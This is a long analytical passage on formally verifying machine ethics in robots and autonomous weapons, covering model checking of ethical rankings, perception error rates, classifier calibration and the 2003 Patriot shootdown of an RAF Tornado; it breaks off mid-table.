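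In one example, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner offers three routes:

| Route | What the aircraft might hit or damage | Ranks (4 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Itself, runway lights | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | Itself, the member of staff | 1, 3 |
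| Continue straight on | The manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent compares the worst violation of each plan first, and counts violations only to break ties. It turns left, which violates two concerns, because continuing straight on violates a single concern that is more serious than either. The ranking does not measure how badly a plan violates a concern, so a route that might hit one person and a route that might hit twenty get the same label.

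The full study, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), proves that the agent executes the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs. If it chooses a plan that violates a principle, every alternative is at least as bad.

This proof depends on the ranking. The program listing for the brake failure in the earlier paper has the numbers reversed, with 4 for damage to the agent's own aircraft and 1 for hitting the manned one. This is probably a slip, because the paper reports that the agent turned left. But an agent that used those numbers and still treated 4 as the worst would drive straight into the manned aircraft. The comparative property would still hold, because both alternatives are worse under that ranking.

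Correct labels matter just as much. If the planner did not detect the member of staff, it would label turning right as a risk only to the aircraft, and the agent would turn right. The phrase "to the best of its beliefs" covers this case too. In the 2013 prototype, the planners were short programs written for each scenario, so the labels were correct from the start.

### Predicting what each action would do

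ETHAN receives its labels from a planner, but Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a robot that calculates harm itself, using a component called a consequence engine. Before the robot acts, the engine simulates every available action, along with the likely movements of nearby people, and scores the outcome for each person and for the robot. In their example, being safe scores 0, a collision scores 4 and falling into a hole scores 10. If the humans are equally safe whatever the robot does, it can pursue its own goal. Otherwise it must take the action that is least bad for the humans, even if that means bumping into one of them.

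The team tested this with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, on a surface with a hole. One e-puck had the consequence engine, and others stood in for humans walking towards the hole. The first robot could save a stand-in by moving into its path, because the stand-ins turned away from obstacles. With one stand-in, the robot succeeded every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on sensor noise, which stand-in moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both.

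In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield then rebuilt the engine as a program that a model checker could run. The physical robot's engine had added up weighted scores, whereas the new version first selects the actions that are best for humans and then, from these, the ones that are best for the robot.

The robot and two humans started along one side of a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the centre. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could reach any square in one move, but only in a straight line.

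The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because in some runs the hole lies between the robot and a human, so the robot would fall in before it got there. The team therefore proved a weaker property for each human, which for the first human is:

□((B danger(h1) ∧ B path_to(h1)) → □¬B fallen(h1))

If the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to the human, it will never believe that the human has fallen in.

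The team had not expected this to hold for both humans, because the robot should have to abandon one if both were in danger at once. That choice never arose on this grid. The robot could not detect danger until a human had moved, and by then its own first move had taken it to a far corner. Whenever both humans were in danger, the hole blocked its way to the second. The proof therefore doesn't show what the robot would do if it had to choose between two people.

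The team also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities. In the grid, the first human never falls in and the second falls in with a probability of 0.71875. At least one human is therefore always safe, and both are safe about 28% of the time. In the physical trials, at least one was safe 58% of the time and both were safe 9% of the time. The grid robot crosses the whole area in one step, and its humans move at random instead of walking steadily, so these differences don't mean that either calculation was wrong. But predictions based on the grid would have greatly overestimated how many people the physical robot would save.

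### Testing the choice without the grid

The team made better use of the model checker by removing the grid. They gave the engine four abstract actions and let the checker attach any combination of four outcomes to each: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision and robot in a collision. This produced 65,536 possible assignments of outcomes to actions. The checker proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. Similar results for the other outcomes confirmed that the engine follows the intended order of priorities.

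These results hold for any robot and any surroundings, but they cover only predicted harm. The engine also evaluates just one action ahead, so it can choose a harmless action that leaves only harmful ones at the next step.

### Rankings that go round in a circle

Winfield's group later moved to humanoid robots and added a planner to the engine. When every ordinary task would leave the human too close to danger, the planner suggests up to three points where the robot could step into the human's path. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues describe the system in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They tested it with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect humans first, then obey orders, then protect itself. They chose the laws for being simple and well known, and acknowledge the laws' shortcomings.

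The robot compares tasks in pairs, and for each law, one task may be better or the two may be equally good. The model checker tried every possible result of these comparisons. With two tasks, it examined 1,192 states and verified each law in under a minute. With three tasks, the researchers stopped the check after a week.

Bremner and colleagues also used the checker to test whether the robot always eventually selects a task, and it quickly found a counterexample. If task 1 is better than task 2, task 2 is better than task 3, and task 3 is better than task 1, no task is the best and the robot selects none. Real distances cannot produce such a cycle, so they excluded circular results. The checker then verified all the properties for three tasks, examining about 1.7 million states and taking around three days for each property.

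The exclusion is reasonable for distances, but it would be risky for human judgements. Suppose three officers each rank a museum, a hotel and a power station by how bad it would be to destroy them, and the program follows the majority on each pair. Even if each officer's ranking is consistent, the majority may prefer to spare the museum over the hotel, the hotel over the power station and the power station over the museum. A falling weapon that must hit one of the three might then find no best option.

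To guard against bad assumptions, Bremner and colleagues mention using one description of the assumptions to generate both the environment for the model checker and a monitor that runs with the robot. If the monitor detects that an assumption has failed, the proof does not cover the robot's situation. A weapon could then hold fire.

### Changing the rules with the situation

A single ranking will not suit every situation. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, introduces JUNO, a BDI agent that updates its ethical rules as its surroundings change. The paper's example is a smart home that can turn on lights, switch on a games console or evacuate the residents.

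Each context has a condition and a list of changes to JUNO's default rules. For example, under the condition "night", being able to see no longer has any value, since most people are asleep. In every cycle, JUNO takes in percepts, works out which contexts apply, returns to its default rules and adds the changes for those contexts. It then passes the result to an ethical reasoner, which returns the permitted actions. If there are none, JUNO does nothing.

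Returning to the default each time prevents an earlier context's changes from lasting after it ends. Contexts can also overlap, so Dennis and colleagues require that any two contexts that can apply together never give the same item different values. For example, a drone might have a context "in town" that lowers the limit on civilian harm to 0.1 and a context "defending friendly troops" that raises it to 0.5. Since troops sometimes need defending in a town, planners would have to settle the limit before the mission to satisfy JUNO's consistency rule.

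The team tried two ethical theories. A utilitarian reasoner adds up the value of all of an action's consequences and permits the actions with the highest total. A Kantian reasoner forbids using anyone merely as a means to someone else's end. A house controlled by the utilitarian reasoner switches on the games console to quieten noisy children when a parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. Under the Kantian reasoner, it does this only when the parent is wrapping presents, because the children benefit from the presents.

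Both versions must still get people out of a burning house. The team expressed this key value as a property that must hold in every context:

□(B fire → ◇D evacuate)

D means the agent has attempted an action. The model checker checked every combination of contexts and every order in which they could change, and proved the property for both reasoners.

Rules of engagement change more often than family rules, so this method would be useful to a military. Planners could change the limits for a new phase of an operation and then check that the weapon still never fires at a crew it believes has surrendered. If a change broke that property, the counterexample would show which combination of contexts was responsible.

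### The house that would not evacuate

The fire property failed in a third version of the house, which used a form of the principle of double effect that bans using something bad as a means to something good. The researchers had assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because lights use electricity, and +10 to people being safe.

At night, people need the lights on to see their way out. The lights are therefore a means to safety, and because their value is negative, the principle forbids the plan. The house does not evacuate people, even though the benefit would far exceed the harm.

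Dennis and Fisher (2024) use this example in *Specifying Agent Ethics* to show why it isn't enough for the people affected to read and approve the rules. Each line of the model looks sensible, and even the designers missed the consequence. They could not at first agree on how to correct it, but now lean towards treating electricity use as a later effect of the lights, so that the lights no longer count as a bad means.

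The ethical governor also draws on double effect, so a military version could fail in a similar way. Suppose a planner gives a small negative value to revealing the drone's position, and the drone must radio a warning before civilians can leave a target area. A strict ban on bad means would forbid the warning because it reveals the drone's position.

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties worth checking into two groups. The first covers whether the program follows its ethical theory, for example by always choosing the least bad option. The house that stayed shut would pass this check because it applied double effect correctly. The second covers whether the theory and its values lead to the right action in situations where people already know what that is, such as a fire at night.

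They give an emergency landing by an ETHAN aircraft as an example of the second group. The aircraft may be able to reach an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines or a field with people in it. The model checker tried every combination of available places and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft uses the road only if it cannot reach an empty field. For the brake failure, a similar check that the aircraft never continues straight if it can turn left would immediately reveal the reversed ranking.

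Someone still has to choose the situations and decide the right answers. *Formal verification of moral values in MAS* proposes deriving properties from an ordering of conflicting moral rules, which could reduce the work of writing properties by hand. But any error in the ordering will carry over to the derived properties, so they belong to the first group. For a weapon, lawyers should write the scenario checks without seeing the ordering, so that a mistake in one is less likely to appear in the other.

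Dennis and Fisher also imagine systems that learn their users' values while running. Such a system could check any new ranking against standard scenarios and alert someone if the ranking fails.

### Dividing the governor into several agents

A consequence engine can simulate a collision, but simulation is much less useful for judging whether a robot has invaded somebody's privacy. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher therefore proposed a governor with several evidence reasoners, each covering one ethical feature, and an arbiter to make the decision. *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (2022) implements a similar design in Jason, another BDI language. The implementation has an evidential reasoner, an arbiter and an execution agent, all independent of any particular application. One case study uses utilitarian reasoning and the other uses obligations and prohibitions.

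In a weapon, one reasoner might look for protected buildings, another for civilians and a third for signs of surrender. Engineers could improve the surrender reasoner without changing the arbiter, and a proof about the arbiter would still hold as long as the reasoner kept sending the same kinds of statement. They would also need to check what the arbiter does when a reasoner crashes and sends nothing, because an arbiter that interprets no message as "no civilians" would be dangerous. A model checker can find this fault if the modelled environment includes such crashes.

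### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

Verification before deployment doesn't stop a robot from breaking a rule if its other software changes later. Run-time enforcement adds a component that monitors the robot and corrects its actions. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built one for SLEEC rules, which have explicit exceptions, and describe it in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*.

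In their scenario, a care robot for diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre follows nine rules, including one for when a patient stops exercising. A monitor converts sensor data into conditions, a formal model of the rules determines the required action, and another component sends that action to the robot. People can replace the rules without stopping or rewriting the rest of the software.

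The researchers generated 750 test cases with random conditions, and the enforcer chose the expected action in all of them. Each decision took 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. A drone flying at 50 metres per second would travel about four metres in the average decision time, which is acceptable for many decisions but perhaps not for cancelling a shot at the last moment. Evaluating the rules took less than two milliseconds, and most of the rest was communication and surrounding processing. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses but stayed small for rule sets as large as those in published examples.

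The results of the 750 tests are strong evidence that the program implements the rules correctly, though weaker than a proof. The nine rules have about 23 clauses. If each clause depended on its own yes-or-no condition, there would be more than eight million combinations, and the tests would cover only a tiny fraction of them. The tests also supplied the conditions directly, without using the robot's perception. De Sanctis and colleagues showed one rule working on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype did not yet enforce time limits.

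The order of exceptions needs care in this system because the last exception that applies overrides the earlier ones. Suppose a weapon's default is to strike a convoy. The first exception is to hold fire if civilians are near, and the second is to strike if the convoy is shooting at friendly troops. If both exceptions apply, the weapon strikes with civilians nearby. The rule's author may have intended that, subject to a proportionality check, or may just have added the exception about troops last. Swapping the two exceptions would reverse the decision, and the enforcer would apply either order as written.

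### A learned judge of right and wrong

Every system so far uses explicit values or rules. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* replaces the ethical judgement with a trained language model. Its input is a written description of the robot arm's task. The model estimates the probability that the task is unacceptable, and a formula turns this into a risk score:

R = 0.6 × p(unsafe) + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

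Uncertainty is 1 minus the higher of the model's two probabilities, and variance measures how far apart they are. If R reaches a fixed threshold, the arm moves to a safe position.

The model had learned from a public collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It was right on about 73% of the examples held back from training. It accepted 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable descriptions, or about a third, and rejected 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. Its errors on the held-back examples grew more severe as training continued, which suggests it was memorising its training examples. The robot tasks were simulated.

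An engineer could easily prove that the arm always moves to safety when R reaches the threshold, but the proof would not cover unacceptable tasks that receive a low score. The uncertainty term raises the score only when the model is uncertain, so it does little to prevent errors made with high confidence. A weapon with this design would have a second learned component, besides its target classifier, whose errors the rules could not correct.

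### The same machinery with harmful values

Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield, who worked on the humanoid version of the consequence engine, found in experiments that small modifications could make an ethical robot behave competitively or even aggressively. A robot has to predict what will harm a person to prevent it, and someone who wants to cause harm can use the same predictions. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent such misuse and that laws and oversight are necessary.

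The JUNO researchers similarly admit that their method could encode unethical behaviour for different contexts just as well. They still favour explicit values because a clear statement of harmful aims is harder to hide from inspectors than a pattern inside a neural network. This helps only if inspectors can see the version the machine is running.

Model checking does not prevent misuse, because a checker can prove that a program follows a malicious ranking. A military would therefore have to protect the ranking as carefully as the program. Arkin's two-person rule for changing the governor's long-term prohibitions could also cover rankings and the properties that the checker uses, since a scenario check gives no protection if a malicious insider can edit it.

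### Using a ranking in a weapon

All of these systems are civilian, and ETHAN's designers explicitly assume a civilian setting. This matters for weapons because ETHAN may break any rule if the alternatives are worse. In one scenario, it ranks ignoring the Rules of the Air as less serious than a collision, as most people would want a pilot to do. The laws of war do not let an attacker break the ban on attacking civilians to avoid a worse outcome. If a designer ranked "friendly troops left unprotected" as worse than "civilians attacked", a model checker could prove the comparative property for a weapon that commits war crimes.

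A safer design would apply the prohibitions first and rank only the options that remain. The program would need to satisfy □(release → ¬B prohibited) whatever the ranking, and the comparative property would apply only to permitted options. Holding fire must always be one of the options, because an agent that selects the least bad option will attack if the planner offers only attacks. A scenario in which every attack is unlawful would reveal this mistake.

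An engineer could check the search for a proportionate strike by comparing the selected strike with the alternatives. If the governor predicts that the selected strike will kill civilians, no other permitted strike that meets the commander's aim should have a lower predicted civilian death toll. Arkin's published search would probably fail this check, because it stops at the first weapon whose harm is tolerable. The counterexample would give lawyers and commanders a specific case to discuss.

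The program also needs a ranking when the weapon can no longer avoid doing damage, as with the drone that has lost its engine or a missile in flight whose target has just surrendered. If the missile can still turn, the program might have only a few seconds to choose whether it comes down in a field, on a road or in a river. Engineers could check every combination of available places before deployment, as Dennis and Fisher did for the aircraft. This would verify that the program always chooses an empty field over a busy road, provided that the perception layer has labelled both correctly.

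## How perception errors pass through correct rules

A missile programmed to always choose an empty field over a busy road will still hit the road if its perception layer swaps the two labels. How often perception errors lead to attacks on the wrong targets depends on the classifier, how the rules treat missing information, and what else is in the area.

### A thousand vehicles on a road

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 vehicles pass along a road under the imagined drone, 20 military and 980 civilian. The classifier recognises 95% of the military vehicles and mislabels 2% of the civilian ones as military. The rule □(release → B military) allows the drone to attack only vehicles it believes to be military, and the drone attacks every such vehicle.

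| | Classified as military | Classified as civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |

The drone strikes 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. It obeys its rule in every attack, because it holds the belief "military" each time. If a model checker proved before the mission that the drone would obey the rule, that proof is still correct, and none of the attacks on civilian vehicles is a counterexample.

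This classifier labels about 979 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so the manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate. But a classifier that labelled every vehicle as civilian would also be 98% accurate on this road.

About half the strikes hit civilians because 2% of a large number can be as many as 95% of a small one. If *s* is the share of vehicles that are military, *r* the share of those that the classifier recognises, and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it mislabels, then:

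share of strikes that hit military vehicles = *s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

The same classifier and the same rule give very different results on different roads:

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Military vehicles struck | Civilian vehicles struck | Share of strikes that hit military vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 49% |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19% |
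| 1 | 1 | 20 | 5% |

If engineers test the classifier on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, they will get the result in the first row. The drone may then fly over a town where the share of military vehicles is closer to that in the last row. Many modern conflicts resemble the town, since fighters without uniforms often move and hide among civilians, as a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog points out. The share of military vehicles can also fall during a mission. Once the drone has destroyed most of those in an area, nearly all the remaining traffic is civilian, and the classifier still mislabels 2% of it.

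If the classifier recognised all 20 military vehicles, the drone would hit one more of them and just as many civilian vehicles. For 19 out of every 20 strikes to hit military vehicles, the designers would have to reduce the share of civilian vehicles mislabelled as military from 2% to about 0.1%, or one of the 980.

The law does not set an acceptable error rate. Sari compares the certainty that different countries require before an attack. Norway's manual requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful. If that standard is read as a probability, the drone on the road just fails it, at 49%. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", while Britain's manual gives the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Sari considers any fixed threshold misconceived, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the risk of a mistake.

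Sari also describes verification as a duty of conduct, so an attacker who takes every feasible step and is still wrong has not necessarily broken it. That defence is much weaker for a commander who knows before launch that about half the strikes will hit civilian vehicles.

An average error rate can also hide a pattern. The 20 mislabelled vehicles might be a random mixture, or they might nearly all be ambulances with snow on their roofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers still look for such patterns by inspecting misclassified images by hand, a slow process. The group, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried using vision language models, which connect images with text, to find and describe the patterns. The method identified distortions the researchers had deliberately added to non-military images. It grouped military images by their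 surroundings, but its descriptions of different groups overlapped.

### False alarms and missed detections

The proof about real hospitals needed the assumption that the drone notices every hospital, □(hospital_near → B hospital_near). The rule about military vehicles needs an assumption in the opposite direction:

□(B military → military)

The assumption is that whenever the drone believes a vehicle is military, the vehicle is in fact military. Mistaking an ambulance for a military vehicle violates this assumption, but failing to recognise an army truck does not.

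A false alarm can wrongly permit an attack, and a missed detection can keep a prohibition from applying. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so they should set the vehicle detector to report "military" only on strong evidence and the hospital detector to report "hospital" even on weak evidence. A single setting for the whole perception layer would make at least one of the rules less safe.

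### When no hospital percept arrives

If the drone never receives the percept "hospital near", for example because smoke hides the hospital's markings, it can fire without violating □(release → ¬B hospital_near).

The stricter rule, □(release → B ¬hospital_near), requires a belief that no hospital is near, not just the absence of a belief that one is. Logic programmers have long distinguished these two kinds of "not". Lecture slides from TU Dresden define one as the absence of the statement *a* from the program's set of conclusions, and the other as the presence of "not *a*" in that set. *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1991) added the second of these to logic programs and showed that a simple preprocessor can remove it. The drone's area_clear percept serves the same purpose as this second kind of "not".

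However, with a separate percept, the drone can now receive "hospital near" and "area clear" together. This could happen if the map shows a hospital that the camera fails to recognise.

| Percepts received | Attack only without a belief that a hospital is near | Attack only with a belief that the area is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital near | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Area clear | Allowed | Allowed |
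| Neither | **Allowed** | Forbidden |
| Both | Forbidden | **Allowed** |

Each rule allows an attack that the other forbids. The safest version combines them:

□(release → (B area_clear ∧ ¬B hospital_near))

### The price of the stricter rule

Suppose the drone finds 100 vehicles and correctly identifies all of them as military. Ten are within 200 metres of a hospital, where its orders forbid an attack. The perception layer then reports the following (again, the figures are invented):

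| Report | Hospital near (10 vehicles) | No hospital near (90 vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital near | 6 | 3 |
| Area clear | 1 | 60 |
| Neither | 3 | 27 |

If the drone can attack as long as it does not believe a hospital is nearby, it makes 87 permitted attacks and 4 forbidden ones. Under the combined rule, it makes 60 permitted attacks and 1 forbidden one. The combined rule therefore prevents three attacks near hospitals, but it also prevents 27 attacks that the orders allow, or nine for each attack near a hospital that it prevents.

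A commander could easily accept losing 27 permitted attacks if the targets were supply trucks, but not if they were rocket launchers about to fire on a city. All 27 are lost in places where the drone has no information, so better perception could reduce the number. If a newer map let the drone report "area clear" in 18 of these cases, the combined rule would block only nine permitted attacks.

The remaining forbidden attack happens because the perception layer reports that an area is clear when it contains a hospital. This error could become much more common if the programmer defines area_clear carelessly. If the software sent area_clear whenever the hospital detector returned nothing, a camera pointed at the sky would produce the percept, and the strict rule would allow the attacks it was meant to stop. The model checker would still prove the rule, because it treats area_clear as a name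 with no further meaning. A better definition would require that the detector had an unobstructed view of the entire 200-metre circle.

For people, the law is closer to the strict version. Under the First Additional Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. A weapon that attacked anyone it had not classified as a civilian would reverse that presumption.

### What a confidence threshold guarantees

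A commander who sets the certainty threshold in Arkin's governor at 0.95 probably expects at most one target in twenty to be wrong. That expectation is correct only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that 95% of vehicles with a score of 0.95 really are military.

Scores that are calibrated in testing can stop being calibrated in use. Suppose the engineers tested the drone's classifier on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, and its scores were accurate there. A score of 0.91 then means odds of about 10 to 1 that the vehicle is military. On the road with 1,000 vehicles, civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, so the odds are 49 times lower:

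odds on the road = score / (1 − score) × 20 / 980

For a score of 0.91, that gives odds of about 0.2 to 1, or a 17% chance that the vehicle is military.

| Score | Chance that the vehicle is military in the test | Chance on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 85% | 10% |
| 0.91 | 91% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 67% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 95% |

The commander would need a threshold of about 0.999 to be wrong about no more than one target in twenty. The calculation also assumes that army trucks and civilian lorries each look as they did in the test. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the share of military vehicles, but in a war they have only an intelligence estimate of that share, and the enemy can change the share by moving its vehicles.

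Other calibration errors are harder to correct. Suppose a threshold of 0.85 leads to the original 19 military and 20 civilian strikes, and the commander raises it to 0.95. If most of the mislabelled civilian vehicles have scores just above 0.85, the drone might strike 16 military vehicles and only 4 civilian ones. But if the classifier gives its mistakes very high scores, the drone might strike 12 military vehicles and 17 civilian ones. In that case, the higher threshold reduces the share of strikes on military vehicles from 49% to 41%. The commander cannot tell from the threshold alone which will happen, and the decision layer cannot distinguish the two cases because it never receives the scores.

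### Surrender, wounds and intentions

Some percepts are close to something a sensor can measure. Sari gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target). It searches for radar emissions and compares them with stored signatures of enemy air-defence radars. The emission it detects also defines the target category. Sari contrasts this with a weapon, modelled on the SPICE-250 guided bomb, that would recognise targets such as mobile artillery from learned visual features. These features are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, so the result depends on how closely the two match.

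It is hard to find even a good proxy for surrender. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) lists perception among the reasons surrender would be hard for robots to recognise. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, but Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may also look much like one about to raise it and shoot.

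The law also protects wounded soldiers who can no longer fight. They may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical help. An engineer might define the percept "surrendered" as raised hands, a white flag or a dropped weapon. The model checker could then prove □(release → ¬B surrendered), but the drone could still fire at an unconscious soldier who is doing none of these things.

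A stricter rule could require evidence that the person is fighting, such as a belief that they are firing a weapon. This would protect the unconscious soldier but also forbid many lawful attacks, for example on soldiers marching to the front. It would not completely solve the problem either, because a person can go from lawful target to protected within seconds.

Direct participation in hostilities, which makes a civilian a lawful target while it lasts, can depend on a person's reasons. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft counts as direct participation if the thief wants to help the enemy, but not if the motive is personal gain. The two thefts could look identical on camera. Engineers could train a classifier to recognise theft, but labelling the thief as "directly participating in hostilities" would still require a guess about the motive.

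A classifier can even recognise an object correctly while the drone's belief about its legal status is wrong. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike, so its legal status changes even though it is still the same bus. The ICRC therefore wants states to allow autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

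*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that these critics misunderstand the principle of distinction, define autonomous weapons too broadly and ignore important aspects of how armed forces develop and use them. The objection is reasonable for existing weapons such as the Phalanx gun, because they operate where the share of lawful targets is high, and their percepts are fairly simple. It is less convincing for a drone that looks for trucks on a public road.

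### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

Even a weapon that defends against missiles can misidentify its target. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it began its descent to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

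The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. Its equipment sent an identification signal and received no reply. The track met all the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that the crew had complied with its rules of engagement.

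People decided to fire the Patriot, so it was not fully autonomous in this case, and its computer used written criteria instead of a learned classifier. But the division of work was similar. The computer classified the target as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew applied a rule that allowed them to fire at one. A property such as □(fire → B anti_radiation_missile) would have held throughout the engagement. Dennis and colleagues see checking an agent's decisions as a way to find out whether it would decide as a human operator would with the same sensor information. An agent that matched this crew's decisions would also have shot down the Tornado.

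The classification criteria were very broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base matched them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which automatically answers signals from friendly forces. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send encrypted signals, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. An encrypted reply would have prevented the classification and the shot.

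The computer counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter would not reply either. Like this check, the hospital rule allows an attack when information is missing, because it treats missing evidence as a sign that there is nothing to protect.

The crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but the inquiry criticised the rules themselves as not robust enough to prevent an attack on a misclassified friendly aircraft. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training focused more on general threats than on false alarms or the specific threat from Iraq. This crew had about a minute to decide. If it had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a stricter rule that made the crew wait would have been dangerous if the threat had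 been real.

The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and did not have a full picture of the airspace. The inquiry also criticised misleading instructions about flying without IFF and aircraft routes that did not take the Patriot batteries into account. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

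The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined the Patriot's performance in the whole war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. But Patriots fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people in total.

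Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If every unit had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. Even a hypothetical error rate of one in a million would then have produced two or three false identifications. The danger is the same as on the road with few military vehicles, but here non-targets outnumber targets by far more.

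The Defense Science Board also found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war, and that air-defence systems shared too little information. It described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The crew that shot down the Tornado could already hold fire, but had little information they could use to question the computer's classification.

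## Checking the rules together with measured perception errors

A rule can require the kind of wait that might have saved the Tornado. Suppose the imagined drone photographs a vehicle, flies on for a few seconds, photographs it again, and may attack only if the classifier labels it "military" both times.

An ordinary model checker can prove that the drone obeys this rule, but it can't calculate how many civilian vehicles the second look will save, because it checks every possible percept without treating any as more likely than another. Probabilistic model checking assigns measured probabilities to some of these possibilities and computes how likely an outcome is.

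### Turning a confusion matrix into a model

Engineers first run the classifier on images whose contents they already know. They count the answers in a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each reported class. Using the same invented error rates as before, a test on 2,000 images might give:

| | Reported as military | Reported as civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 950 | 50 |
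| Civilian vehicles | 20 | 980 |

Dividing each number by its row total gives a probability. For example, the classifier reports a civilian vehicle as military with a probability of 20 / 1,000, or 2%. These become the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, a model that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The engineers then join this chain to the drone's decision logic:

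1. A vehicle appears. It is military with probability 0.02 and civilian with probability 0.98.
2. The classifier reports "military" with probability 0.95 if the vehicle is military and 0.02 if it is civilian.
3. If the report is "civilian", the drone flies on. If it is "military", the drone takes a second look, with the same probabilities.
4. If the second report is also "military", the drone attacks.

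The property is now a question with a number as its answer. In the notation of the model checker PRISM, where F means "eventually", it is:

P=? [F (attack ∧ civilian)]

For each vehicle that appears, the answer is 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.02, or about 0.0004. The model needs only the four numbers in the matrix, though the classifier may contain millions.

A full BDI agent is harder to combine with probabilities than this four-step rule. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposed the Limited Instruction Set Agent, a BDI-style design for this purpose. Most later work on learned perception uses simpler controllers.

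### When the second look repeats the first

With a single look, about 51% of the vehicles that the drone attacks on the road are civilian. If the errors in the two looks are independent, the second look changes this dramatically:

- military vehicles attacked: 20 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 18.05
- civilian vehicles attacked: 980 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.39
- civilian share: 0.39 / (18.05 + 0.39) = 2%

The drone misses about one more military vehicle and spares about 19 civilian ones. The chance that it attacks at least one of the 980 civilian vehicles is still 1 − (1 − 0.0004)<sup>980</sup>, or about 32%.

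But the two photographs show the same vehicle, in the same paint and the same light, a few seconds apart. Suppose that a share *c* of second looks simply repeat the first answer and the rest are independent. The chance of two "military" reports is then:

- for a military vehicle: 0.95 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.95)
- for a civilian vehicle: 0.02 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.02)

If half of second looks repeat the first look's result, these come to 0.926 and 0.0102. The drone attacks 18.5 military and 10 civilian vehicles, so 35% of the vehicles it attacks are civilian.

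| Second looks that repeat the first | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Civilian share |
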